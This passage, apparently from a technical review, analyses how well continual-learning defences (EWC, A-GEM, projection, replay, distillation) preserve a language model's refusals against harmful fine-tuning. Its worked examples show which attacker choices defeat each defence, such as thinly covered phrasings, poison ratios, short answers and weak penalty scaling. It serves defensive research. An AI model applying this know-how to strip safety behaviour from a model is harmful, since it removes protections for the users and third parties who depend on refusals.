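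Henning and colleagues note that methods that carry one posterior from task to task need a trade-off solution to exist. Harmful fine-tuning has no such solution, so the penalty can only set a point between two incompatible behaviours. The attacker can shift that point by supplying more harmful examples.

### The wrong data and the wrong labels

van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that papers rarely state how they computed the Fisher, and compared five ways of doing it. The exact way considers every possible answer to every old input and weights each answer by the model's own probability. A cheaper version does this for only 500 old examples. Others draw one answer per input at random from the model, or use only the correct answer from the data set, which gives the "empirical" Fisher. The crudest averages the gradients over a batch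 of examples before squaring them, and popular software libraries use it.

In the refusal example, nearly all of the Fisher comes from the harmful answer. The model would give that answer only about once in 150 times, but its log probability is very sensitive to the logit. The empirical Fisher uses only the refusal, so its value is 0.000045 instead of 0.0066. The last column of the table uses this shortcut, and at a strength of 100 the refusal rate is 4 per cent instead of 97.

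On benign tasks the choice of Fisher estimate matters much less, provided the trainer retunes the penalty strength. In van de Ven's experiment, a network learned to classify ten kinds of photograph, two kinds at a time. It reached 84.9 per cent accuracy with the exact Fisher, 83.3 with the empirical one and 69.5 without any protection. On handwritten digits all five versions did about equally well, but the batched version needed a strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Van de Ven therefore warns against copying the best strength from another paper. The problem is worse for a provider, which would have to choose the strength before seeing a hostile customer's data.

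Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, found the same weakness in image classifiers. When a network is confident and correct, the gradient almost vanishes, so EWC underestimates the importance of the weights that produce the correct answer. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, extended this to other losses. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the squared size of its output gradient, so examples that the model fits well hardly count, even though later training can still make the model forget them. In the two-answer model, one borderline request with a logit of 0 counts as much as about 5,600 requests that the model refuses with a logit of 5. Wiest also found that corrupted examples with high loss dominate the empirical Fisher, so a few mislabelled examples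 in the safety data could determine most of what the penalty protects.

Batching causes another problem when the safety data mixes refusals with helpful answers, as the data of Alssum and colleagues does. A parameter that makes the model more inclined to refuse everything has opposite gradients on refusals and helpful answers. If these gradients cancel within a batch, the parameter appears unimportant in the batched Fisher, even though an attack would obviously aim to make the model less inclined to refuse.

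EWC's protection depends on the inputs in the safety data as well as the labels. In a linear model, if a harmful request is orthogonal to all the safety data, the full Fisher matrix is zero in that request's direction, so the penalty does not protect its refusal. Real requests overlap more than that, but an attacker can look for phrasings, languages or topics that the safety data covers thinly, and the trainer cannot tell from the Fisher alone that something is missing.

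### The missing cross terms

The diagonal approximation ignores interactions between parameters. Suppose two parameters each have a diagonal Fisher entry of 1 and their off-diagonal entry is 0.9, so changes in the same direction reinforce each other. If both parameters increase by 1, the full matrix gives a penalty of ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9, while the diagonal gives 1.0. If one increases by 1 and the other decreases by 1, the full matrix gives 0.1, while the diagonal still gives 1.0. The diagonal therefore underestimates the penalty by almost half in the damaging direction and overestimates it tenfold in the nearly harmless one.

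These errors cancel on average over random directions, because the average penalty depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries, which EWC keeps. But harmful fine-tuning does not move in a random direction. For a single request, the gradient that makes the harmful answer more likely lies along the same line as the gradient of the refusal, and the full Fisher is largest along that line. If that gradient is spread evenly over n parameters, the diagonal penalty in this direction is only 1/n of the full one. A real Fisher mixes many requests, so the error should be less extreme, but the diagonal still underestimates the penalty most in the directions the attacker moves.

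Kirkpatrick and colleagues reported evidence of the general problem in the original paper. They trained a network on a single Atari game, then added random noise to its weights. Noise shaped to avoid weights with high Fisher information did less harm than uniform noise, so the diagonal is informative. But noise confined to directions that the Fisher predicted would have no effect did just as much harm as the shaped noise. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which parameters are unimportant.

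Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the interactions between weights in the same layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Fisher has a trillion entries. They approximated this block as a Kronecker product, which builds it from two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, with 2 million entries in total. On a sequence of 50 scrambled-digit tasks, their method kept the average accuracy above 90 per cent, nearly as good as training on all the tasks together. On five image data sets learned in turn, it averaged 85.4 per cent, compared with 83.0 for EWC. The method still treats interactions between different layers as zero, although fine-tuning normally changes many layers together.

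Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, studied networks that generate images by removing noise from them. They trained one small enough to compute its full Fisher. The diagonal approximation had a relative error near 1 at every noise level, meaning that it missed almost everything. When the images were mostly noise, the gradients of different examples lay nearly along a single line, so one direction described most of the matrix. They replaced the diagonal penalty with

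(λ/2) · c · (μ · (θ − θ_A))²

where μ is the average gradient and c a scaling constant. This costs no more to compute than the diagonal. It also charges nothing for any movement at right angles to μ, which is a sensible economy if one direction holds nearly all the curvature, but leaves an attacker a great many free directions if it doesn't. Nobody should assume that a language model's refusals have the same structure, since the theoretical argument is specific to noise removal.

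### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested one penalty around the parameters learned for task A and another around those learned for task B. Huszár showed that this counts task A twice, because training on task B already included the penalty for task A. The correct recursion keeps a single penalty, centred on the most recent parameters, and weights it by the sum of the Fisher information matrices of all earlier tasks.

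A one-parameter example shows the difference. Suppose three tasks have equal curvature and their best parameter values are 0, 3 and 6, so training on all three together would give 3. The parameter is at 0 after task A and, with the penalty, at 1.5 after task B. With two penalties, centred on 0 and 1.5, task C moves it to 2.5, which is closer to task A's best value than joint training would put it. With Huszár's single penalty, centred on 1.5 and with twice the weight, task C moves it to 3, the same value as joint training.

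If safety training is the first task and every customer's job a later one, the bias that Huszár removed helps the defender. Suppose the same harmful job runs four times in the refusal example at strength 100. If the provider keeps the penalty centred on the original parameters and adds no other penalty, the refusal rate is 97 per cent after every job, because the equilibrium does not depend on where training starts. Under Huszár's recursion, each job starts from a centre that the previous one has shifted, so the rate falls from 97 per cent after the first job to 90, 78 and then 64 per cent. The exact Bayesian answer after four jobs is 96 per cent. Henning and colleagues describe this general problem with approximate updating, in which each round amplifies the errors of the one before.

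Huszár's correction is right for a learner that values all tasks equally, but not for a provider that wants to preserve one of them. Such a provider should keep the penalty's original centre and Fisher information, so that a customer's fine-tuning job never redefines what counts as old behaviour.

### Stronger penalties and better Fishers

The defender can respond by raising λ, which works in the example. Refusal survives at λ = 100, and at λ = 1,000 the model refuses 99.2 per cent of the time, almost as often as before.

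Raising the penalty strength makes the model less able to learn new tasks, and the Fisher restricts uncertain predictions more than confident ones. At a strength of 100, the penalty on the refusal logit has a stiffness of 0.66, while a parameter that governs an uncertain prediction, with a Fisher of 0.25, gets a stiffness of 25. A benign task that pulls on that parameter with a force of 1 moves it by 0.04, compared with 4 at a strength of 1. To protect the model's most confident predictions, the provider must nearly freeze its least certain ones, which are often what a customer wants to change. With the empirical Fisher, reaching the same stiffness on the refusal logit would take a strength of about 15,000.

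Ritter and colleagues measured this trade-off on their scrambled digits. At a penalty strength of 1, the network learned the newest task well, but its accuracy on the first task fell. At 100, it stayed accurate on the first task but could not learn new ones properly. At 3, the best setting, their layer-by-layer Fisher gave similar accuracy on the first and latest tasks. They found no such balance for the diagonal Fisher at any strength they tried.

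Ritter and colleagues' second experiment was harder because the two tasks conflicted. The network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with all ten outputs available throughout, so the first task taught it never to answer 5 to 9. Earlier researchers had reported accuracy of just over 50 per cent for EWC, about what a network would score if it forgot the first task or failed to learn the second. Ritter and colleagues did significantly better, but they needed stronger penalties and had to lower the learning rate as the strength rose to keep training from diverging. A strong penalty makes ordinary gradient steps overshoot, and the smaller steps needed to prevent this make fine-tuning slower.

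The other response is to improve the Fisher. Liu and Chang reverse the signs of the logits while computing importance, which makes a confident answer look like a confident mistake and so gives it a large gradient. In the refusal example, this raises the importance from 0.000045 to 0.99. Wiest instead divides out the size of each example's output gradient, so that all old examples count about equally. On ImageNet-R, an image-classification benchmark, this change alone improved accuracy over EWC by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1. Both methods stop EWC from underweighting confident refusals, which helps a defender, but they make the penalty too large. At strength 1, the modified penalty for moving the logit to 0 is about 12, while the true loss is 0.69. A customer whose task needs some of the same parameters also faces this penalty.

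Whether an estimate is good also depends on the threat. Liu and Chang criticise memory aware synapses, a variant that measures how sensitive the outputs are to each weight, for protecting weights behind answers that the model has already pushed to a very low probability. They consider this redundant because such answers hardly affect the prediction. But an attacker using harmful fine-tuning is trying to raise the probability of such answers, so protection that is wasted on benign tasks may be useful here.

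A more accurate Fisher matrix cannot prevent forgetting when no single set of weights solves both the old and new tasks. Wang and colleagues compared their one-direction penalty with the diagonal one on 1,000 classes of images, learned 50 at a time. They measured forgetting as the deterioration in a standard distance between generated and real images. Used alone, the one-direction penalty did worse, with forgetting of 41.3 against 34.2 for the diagonal. They attribute this to task solutions that barely overlap. When they also trained the network to imitate its earlier self on images it had generated, forgetting fell to 15.2 with their penalty and 25.8 with the diagonal, while imitation alone left it at 46.2. The one-direction penalty was therefore useful once imitation had brought the solutions together. Imitation could do this because the tasks were compatible, whereas in harmful fine-tuning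 the old and new answers conflict.

### What holds close to the old parameters

If training lowers the total objective, the final penalty cannot exceed the starting loss on the new data, whatever data the attacker chooses. This is because training starts at the old parameters, where the penalty is zero and the total objective equals the loss on the new data, and a loss of this kind is never negative. The provider can compute the starting loss before training.

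In the refusal example, one harmful answer has a starting loss of 5.0. At a penalty strength of 100, this loss limits the logit's displacement to 3.9, so the model must still refuse at least 75 per cent of the time. At equilibrium it refuses 97 per cent of the time. At a strength of 10, the limit is 12.3, which is large enough for refusal to disappear.

The guarantee bounds only Fisher-weighted distance, so parameters with a Fisher value of zero can move any distance without penalty. A provider can bound movement in all directions by adding a constant to every Fisher entry, but this adds the kind of uniform penalty that kept Kirkpatrick's network from learning its second task properly. Even then, the bound limits the old loss only if the second-order expansion is accurate over the distance allowed.

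The quadratic approximation is accurate over short distances if it includes the slope. When the refusal logit falls by 0.5, the slope and curvature together account for 96 per cent of the rise in loss, and when it falls by 1 they account for 88 per cent. The curvature alone, which is all that EWC's penalty includes, accounts for 19 and 29 per cent respectively. Close to the old parameters, most of the damage in this example comes from the slope, which EWC assumes to be zero. Projection methods use that slope.

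## Projection methods and the curvature they leave out

Projection methods need stored examples of the old task, or gradients computed from them, to work out how each update would affect the old loss. A provider can store both during safety training.

### The A-GEM rule

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) compares g, the gradient on the customer's batch, with g_ref, the gradient on a batch drawn at random from the stored examples. Training moves the parameters against g, so a small step raises the stored loss when the dot product g · g_ref is negative. In that case A-GEM replaces g with

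g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref

and otherwise it leaves g alone. If g_ref = (2, 0) and g = (−3, 4), the dot product is −6 and the rule gives (0, 4). The component that would have raised the stored loss has gone, and the other is intact. According to the proof in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, g̃ is the closest vector to g that does not conflict with g_ref.

To first order, a step of size η changes the stored loss by −η g̃ · g_ref, which is never positive. A-GEM therefore guarantees that a small enough step causes no first-order rise in the average loss on the sampled batch. The argument does not depend on where g came from, so the guarantee also holds for hostile data, unlike the theorems on cyclic and random orders. In the refusal example, a harmful answer to a stored request has a gradient exactly opposite to the refusal's, so A-GEM removes all of it. The logit stays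 at 5, whereas EWC at a strength of 10 let the refusal rate fall to 37 per cent.

A-GEM's guarantee covers only the average over its stored examples, so an update can still weaken some of them. Suppose the store holds refusals about fraud, with gradient (1, 0), and refusals about weapons, with gradient (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). A new gradient of (−1, 2) has a positive dot product with that average, so A-GEM applies it unchanged, although it weakens the refusals about fraud. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced the parent method, GEM, which checks each old task separately. GEM would catch this case if the provider treated each category of harm as a task. A-GEM gives up the separate checks, and runs about 100 times faster than GEM with about a tenth of the memory.

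### Orthogonal gradients and null spaces

A-GEM uses the gradient of the loss, so, like the empirical Fisher, it gives little weight to examples that the model fits well. One request with a logit of 0 contributes as much to the average gradient as about 75 requests with a logit of 5. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the gradient of the model's output, which does not vanish when the model is confident. After the old task, the trainer computes this gradient for each stored example, then subtracts from every new-task update its components along these gradients. This is stricter than A-GEM because it also blocks updates that would have improved the old answers.

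The trainer computes the old gradients once, at the old parameters, because continual learning usually assumes that the old data is no longer available. Farajtabar and colleagues justify this by assuming, as EWC does, that a large network has a solution to both tasks close to the old one. They found that high learning rates hurt the method, since a larger step is more likely to leave the region where the old gradients are still accurate. After five scrambled-digit tasks, with 200 stored gradients per task, the network's accuracy on the first task was 79.5 per cent. It was 85.5 per cent with A-GEM, 64.5 with EWC, 60.6 with ordinary training, and 93.2 with training on all five tasks together. Projection helped, but the network still lost a good deal of accuracy on the first task, even though the later tasks were not chosen to do harm.

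Storing gradients also takes a lot of memory. For N gradients of a model with d parameters, the method stores N × d numbers and does a similar amount of arithmetic at each update, according to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026). With 200 gradients and 7 billion parameters, it stores 1.4 trillion numbers, or 2.8 terabytes at two bytes each. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) describes such storage as prohibitive for deep networks.

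Null-space projection constrains the update to each layer separately. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔW·x = 0 for every stored input x, the layer's output on the stored examples does not change, so the next layer receives the same input as before. If every layer obeys this rule, the network's answers to the stored examples stay exactly the same, however large the step. But each independent stored input removes one direction in which the layer can still learn. A layer with 4,096-dimensional inputs has no free direction left after 4,096 independent inputs, and each token can supply one, so about 40 refusals of 100 tokens could use them all. To let the model keep learning, a trainer has to protect only the directions in which the stored inputs are largest, which preserves the stored answers only approximately.

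### Small steps on a curved surface

A step s changes the stored loss by g_ref · s + ½ sᵀHs, plus smaller terms, where H is the curvature matrix of the stored loss. A-GEM keeps the first term from being positive and ignores the second. If the step has length 0.01 and the curvature along it is 100, the second term is ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005. A thousand such steps can add 5 to the stored loss, which in the refusal example lowers the refusal rate from 99.3 per cent to below 1 per cent.

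Someone who follows a circular contour by taking straight steps along the tangent drifts outward in the same way, because each step ends slightly outside the circle and the next tangent belongs to a slightly larger one. A-GEM does not correct this drift. In GEM, the method A-GEM builds on, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato first required that the loss on stored examples not exceed its value at the end of the old task. They then replaced this constraint with a check on each update, which removes the need to keep the old model. But once an update has raised the loss, the next check starts from the higher value.

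The figure of 5 assumes that the curvature is 100 along every step, but the curvature may be much lower in most directions. Taking steps a tenth as long would also reduce the total to 0.5, because training would need ten times as many steps to cover the same distance but each would add a hundredth as much. A provider could also measure the stored loss directly and periodically, and return to an earlier copy of the model if the loss has risen.

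None of this protects requests that the store does not cover. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also state the assumption that the stored examples represent the old task. In the linear model, suppose the store holds one request and the customer's harmful request lies at an angle a to it. Projection keeps the answer to the stored request fixed, but the answer to the harmful request still moves at sin²a times its normal speed. That is 75 per cent at 60 degrees and 25 per cent at 30 degrees, where the attacker needs about four times as many steps as without projection. Projection stops the attack completely only at an angle of zero. Storing more requests protects more of them, but it also removes directions that honest customers might need.

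### How training can bend towards the refusals

Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, but if refusals depend on only a few directions among billions, training on something unrelated should hardly affect them. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved this for updates in random directions. If d of a model's n directions are sensitive, about d/n of a random update's squared length falls within them. For 100 directions in a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about one part in 70 million. They therefore looked for why real updates behave differently.

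Their answer is three conditions at the aligned parameters θ*. Here F is the Fisher matrix for the protected behaviour, P projects onto the d directions in which F is largest, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and ∇g is the curvature matrix of that loss.

1. Low-rank sensitivity: F is at least λ in each of the d leading directions, and its values in all the others add up to at most ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first gradient barely touches those directions, so that ‖P g‖ ≤ ε.
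3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ. The vector ∇g g describes how the gradient turns as training follows it, and the condition requires it to turn towards the sensitive directions.

A two-parameter example shows the mechanism. Let x be harmless and y sensitive, let the fine-tuning loss be x + kxy, and start both at zero. The first gradient is (1, 0), so the first step moves only x. Once x has changed, the gradient in y is no longer zero, so y starts to move too. Let t be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, x is about −t and y is about kt²/2. If the old loss is ½Fy², it grows as Fk²t⁴/8.

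Springer and colleagues generalised this in a drift theorem. For ordinary gradient descent with very small steps, and for t up to some limit,

‖F^½ P (θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³)

where O(t³) stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as t³. They also proved that the loss on the protected behaviour is at least half the square of the left-hand side, minus an error of the order of the distance cubed. Combining the two gives their quartic law, that the loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴ for all small t.

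### What the proof supports

The drift bound is uninformative until t exceeds 2ε/γ, because its right-hand side is negative before then. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, reaching that point takes 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The lemma behind the theorem multiplies ε by the square root of the largest value of F, so if that value is 100, it takes 200 steps. The quartic law therefore does not follow for all small t. At t = 2ε/γ, the initial drift and the effect of the curvature can cancel, leaving almost no movement in the sensitive directions. The proof includes part of this restriction, since it applies only "once the quadratic term dominates the linear term".

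The proof has a second gap, even if ε is zero. It bounds the loss from below by γ²t⁴/8 minus an error of order t³, and for small t the error is larger. If the error is exactly t³ and γ = 1, the bound is positive only for t > 8, where the expansion is no longer reliable. In the two-parameter example the old loss is exactly quadratic, so this error is zero and the law holds. The example shows that the mechanism is real, but the general law still needs a sharper proof.

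The factor λ comes from an informal version of the argument, in which γ measures the plain drift and λ converts it into loss. The formal γ already contains F^½, so multiplying by λ counts the sensitivity twice. The last line of the proof gives γ²t⁴, without λ. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues let the sensitive directions rotate during training. This subtracts a term ρt², which is of the same order as the drift. They conclude that the quartic law still holds if γ > ρ, but their own bound requires γ > 2ρ.

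For a defender, the theorem's most important limit is that it describes training without any protection. If the provider removes the component of each update along a fixed set of sensitive directions, the parameters never move along those directions, and the left-hand side of the drift bound stays at zero. A-GEM also stops the drift in the two-parameter example, because the stored loss acquires a slope as soon as y moves, and the rule then blocks further movement. Springer and colleagues conclude that the dominant defences fail because they deal only with the starting point. Their theorem shows this for a defence that checks only the first gradient.

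Even so, projection against fixed directions is not safe indefinitely. It leaves the model's answers unchanged to first order, but curvature in the model's outputs can still change them in proportion to t². If the aligned model fits the safety data perfectly, as Springer and colleagues assume, the loss depends on the square of that change and can grow as t⁴. The exponent is the same, but here it is an upper limit on how fast the loss can grow near the start.

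### Attacks that need no curvature

Springer and colleagues distinguish a first-order regime, in which the first gradient already has a component of at least c along the sensitive directions. The drift then grows as ct and the loss as t². They place tasks that directly modify the protected behaviour in this regime and concentrate on the subtler case. Harmful fine-tuning belongs to the first-order regime, because an example that answers a harmful request has a gradient along the same line as that of the refusal, so the quartic law, which describes accidental damage, does not cover it.

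The table compares the leading terms, with all the constants set to 1.

| Training time t | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Direct attack, t²/2 | Curvature coupling, t⁴/8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0000125 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.125 | 0.0078 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the direct damage by 4 and the indirect damage by 16. The quartic curve for indirect damage can look like a sudden collapse because it stays near zero for so long. But an attacker is better off with the quadratic curve for direct damage, which reaches a loss of 0.005 after 100 steps, while the quartic curve takes about 450. The approximations are unreliable by the last rows, which only show where the curves would cross.

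Projection is best suited to the direct attack because it removes gradients that oppose the stored refusals. It misses the part of the attack that the stored refusals don't cover, and the error from ignoring curvature at each step.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven data sets. They trained each model both by changing all the weights and by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

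| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples selected to do damage | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
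| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They state that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but with LoRA the summaries and the mathematics left LLaMA at 1.10, marginally below where it started.

To explain the differences, they computed an overlap score. It compresses the change in a module's weights to 4,096 numbers by random projection, then measures the length of the result with a Fisher matrix estimated from 100 safe answers and compressed in the same way. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the benign data sets from the damaging ones, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it did not clearly separate them. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions in the weights, which would make the Fisher matrix from before training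 a poor guide. Their formula needs the weight change, which exists only after training, although they present the score as a way to assess risk in advance from the data set and the Fisher matrix alone.

No experiment measured the loss at several points during training, so none tests whether the loss grows as t⁴, t² or at some other rate. The experiments support the first condition, because the Fisher matrix had a few dominant directions. Springer and colleagues did not estimate γ, and the overlap score would also be high for a direct attack.

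### The narrow safety basin

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like almost the opposite result. They subtracted a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and called the difference the alignment direction. They then moved aligned models along this direction and along directions obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data, and measured how far each model could move before its safety broke down. The table gives these distances on the paper's relative scale.

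| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and steep-sided in the others. Their method penalizes the part of each update that is orthogonal to the alignment direction, so only movement along that direction goes unpenalized. Springer and colleagues, by contrast, treat movement in a few directions as dangerous and movement in the rest as nearly harmless.

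The two results can both be true because they measure different things. The Fisher matrix reflects any change in the model's answers, including more refusals, but a safety score does not fall when a model refuses more. The alignment direction also need not be among the directions in which the Fisher matrix is largest.

The method did well in the provider-run setting. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 1,000 news-classification examples with a poison ratio of 0.2, it gave harmful answers 46.8 per cent of the time without the penalty and 6.0 per cent with it. Task accuracy, averaged over five poison ratios from 0 to 0.2, was about the same, at 83.8 per cent against 83.3. On school mathematics with a poison ratio of 0.1, the penalty reduced harmful answers from 56.0 to 14.4 per cent. The harmful examples came from existing collections, so the tests did not measure how well the penalty works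 against data designed to get around it.

There is also a simpler explanation for the result. In a space of billions of dimensions, a typical update is almost entirely orthogonal to any one direction, so the penalty would act much like a uniform pull towards the aligned model. Yang and colleagues found that penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not help, but constraining one direction out of billions would do little anyway. None of their six baselines is a uniform penalty, which would have settled the question. The unpenalised direction is not entirely safe either, because reversing the whole alignment step restores the model without safety training and involves no orthogonal movement to penalise.

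### Keeping the protected directions up to date

The directions that matter for refusals may change during training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the largest value of the Fisher matrix in each layer. Safety training reduced it by about two orders of magnitude in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science question-answering task. Examples chosen for high or low conflict with the safety gradients did about as much damage as random ones, which suggests screening by the initial gradient is not enough.

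Some of this may reflect the model's confidence rather than geometry. Guo and colleagues used the empirical Fisher, which is tiny when the model refuses confidently. In the refusal example, it would rise 11-fold if the logit fell from 5 to 3.8. But a loss of confidence alone should raise the empirical Fisher in every layer, and they saw the middle layers keep flattening while the last ones sharpened.

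One natural response is to re-estimate the protected directions during training. Farajtabar and colleagues could not do this because they assumed that the old data was gone, but a provider can keep its safety data. A-GEM already recomputes its reference gradient at every step, which roughly doubles the number of gradient computations if the two batches are the same size. To protect general ability during safety training, Sun and colleagues use a schedule that needs less computation. They compute M reference gradients every K steps and project against the directions these gradients span. With M = 10 and K = 50, this adds 20 per cent to the number of gradient computations, but the directions can be up to 50 steps out of date. Sun and colleagues describe the protection as local and limited to the chosen reference losses.

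Fresh directions do not remove the curvature error within a step. Springer and colleagues recommend estimating γ before training, though they also say the curvature matrix takes too much computation to obtain. The third condition needs only the product of that matrix with g. Software can calculate this product without building the matrix, using about as much computation as a few extra gradients. Checking the stored loss after a step takes even less computation and includes the effect of curvature.

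All of this requires a provider that runs the training, and fresh directions don't help with requests that the store leaves out. Projection also rejects any first-order rise in the stored loss, however much the customer would gain from it. Rehearsal is more permissive. According to *Rehearsal revealed* (2021), it lets the stored loss rise, to first order, by as much as the loss on the new data falls.

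## Rehearsal and distillation when new data contradicts old data

Rehearsal allows the loss on the stored refusals to rise if the loss on the customer's data falls by at least as much. When that data contradicts the refusals, no training can make both losses small, so the refusal rate depends on how heavily the provider weights each one. Distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one, also requires the provider to weight imitation against fitting the customer's data.

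### Three objectives

Plain replay adds the loss on stored examples to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β · L_store(θ)

The store, which papers often call a buffer, holds prompts with their correct answers, and β sets the weight of the old task.

Dark experience replay, which Buzzega and colleagues introduced in 2020, also stores the old model's logits z for each example. These are the scores that a model gives to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) before it turns them into probabilities. The method penalises the squared distance between the new logits f_θ(x) and the stored ones:

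L(θ) = L_new(θ) + α · average over the store of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

Learning without forgetting stores no old data. It runs the old model on the customer's own inputs and penalises the new model for departing from it there. The original method compared the two models' predictions. Alssum and colleagues instead compare the last hidden states h, the internal vectors from which a model computes its logits:

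L(θ) = L_new(θ) + γ · average over the new data of ‖h_θ(x) − h_old(x)‖²

All three assume that one model can meet both parts of the objective. The first two also assume that the store represents the protected behaviour, and logit matching further assumes that the old model behaved well. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on three harmless tasks in turn, with the same 500 stored examples throughout. The Mistral-7B model answered 52 per cent of harmful test requests before fine-tuning. Plain replay reduced this to 1 per cent because it taught the model the refusals in the store, whereas logit matching left it at 47 per cent.

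Learning without forgetting assumes that the customer's inputs are suitable for comparing the old and new models. If the customer sends school mathematics, the penalty preserves the old model's behavior on mathematics, and refusals survive only if they depend on much the same internal features. The ten "obedience" examples from 2023 contain no harmful requests, so the new model has no refusals to imitate. The method is better suited to openly harmful data, because the attacker then supplies prompts that the old model would refuse.

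### The refusal rate under direct contradiction

Suppose that the customer's harmful examples use the same prompts as the stored refusals, and that the model can only refuse or answer. If refusing has total weight r in the objective, answering has weight h and the model refuses with probability p, the loss on these prompts is

−r log p − h log(1 − p)

Its slope is zero where r/p = h/(1 − p), which gives p = r/(r + h). With one stored batch of refusals per customer batch and β = 1, r is 1 and h is the poison ratio. The table gives the refusal probability at the optimum for a model that started at 99.3 per cent (a refusal logit of 5). Every method has a strength of 1.

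| Poison ratio | Plain replay | Plain replay, half the store refusals | Stored logits | Imitating old predictions on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 83% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 30% | 77% | 63% | 99.1% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 98.2% | 50% |

The 91 per cent for plain replay is the refusal rate the exact Bayesian learner would reach with 5,000 refusals and 500 harmful answers. At that rate, a user who sends the same harmful request ten times gets at least one answer 61 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent before fine-tuning. The next column applies if half the stored examples are harmless prompts with helpful answers, as in the safety data of Alssum and colleagues. This halves r.

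The formula also assumes that every example has equal weight, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average each loss over the tokens of the answers. The first few tokens mostly determine whether the model refuses, so each answer contains about one deciding token, whatever its length. Suppose the stored refusals average 100 tokens and the customer's answers average 5, because most of the job is classification. The deciding token of a harmful example then counts 20 times as much as that of a refusal, and at a poison ratio of 10 per cent the refusal rate falls from 91 to 33 per cent. A provider can avoid this by averaging over examples instead of tokens.

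Stored logits do much better than EWC in this calculation. The gradient from the harmful data on the refusal logit is at most h, while the opposing gradient from the penalty keeps growing as the logit moves away from its stored value. Lowering the logit from 5 to 0 incurs a penalty of 12.5 if the scores for refusing and answering each move by 2.5. The EWC penalty for the same change at the same strength is 0.083.

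That advantage depends on how the penalty is scaled. The 12.5 is a sum over all the logits, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado average over the vocabulary. With 32,000 possible tokens, the same change gives a penalty of only 0.0004, and at a poison ratio of 10 per cent the refusal rate would fall to 0.3 per cent. This is an extreme case, since a real network can rarely change two logits without changing the others. The weak penalty also matters less on harmless data, which doesn't consistently train the model away from refusing. But a penalty strength chosen because it works on honest customers' data may be thousands of times too small to protect refusals against a hostile customer.

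For learning without forgetting, the calculated refusal rate does not depend on the poison ratio. The harmful answers and the old model's refusals come from the same examples, so adding more of them strengthens both equally. At strength γ the refusal rate is 0.993γ/(1 + γ), or 90 per cent at γ = 10. The version that Alssum and colleagues tested did depend on the ratio, working at 10 per cent and failing at 20. They suggest that imitation becomes hard to optimise when the training data differs greatly from what the old model learned from, an effect this calculation leaves out.

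### Requests outside the store

Real harmful data rarely repeats the stored prompts, so the result depends on how far the model generalises from each set. Qi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of refusals and harmful examples and measured a harmfulness rate of 23 per cent, whereas the formula predicts that the model would answer half of all harmful requests. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the measured rate counts only the worst answers and the training was short.

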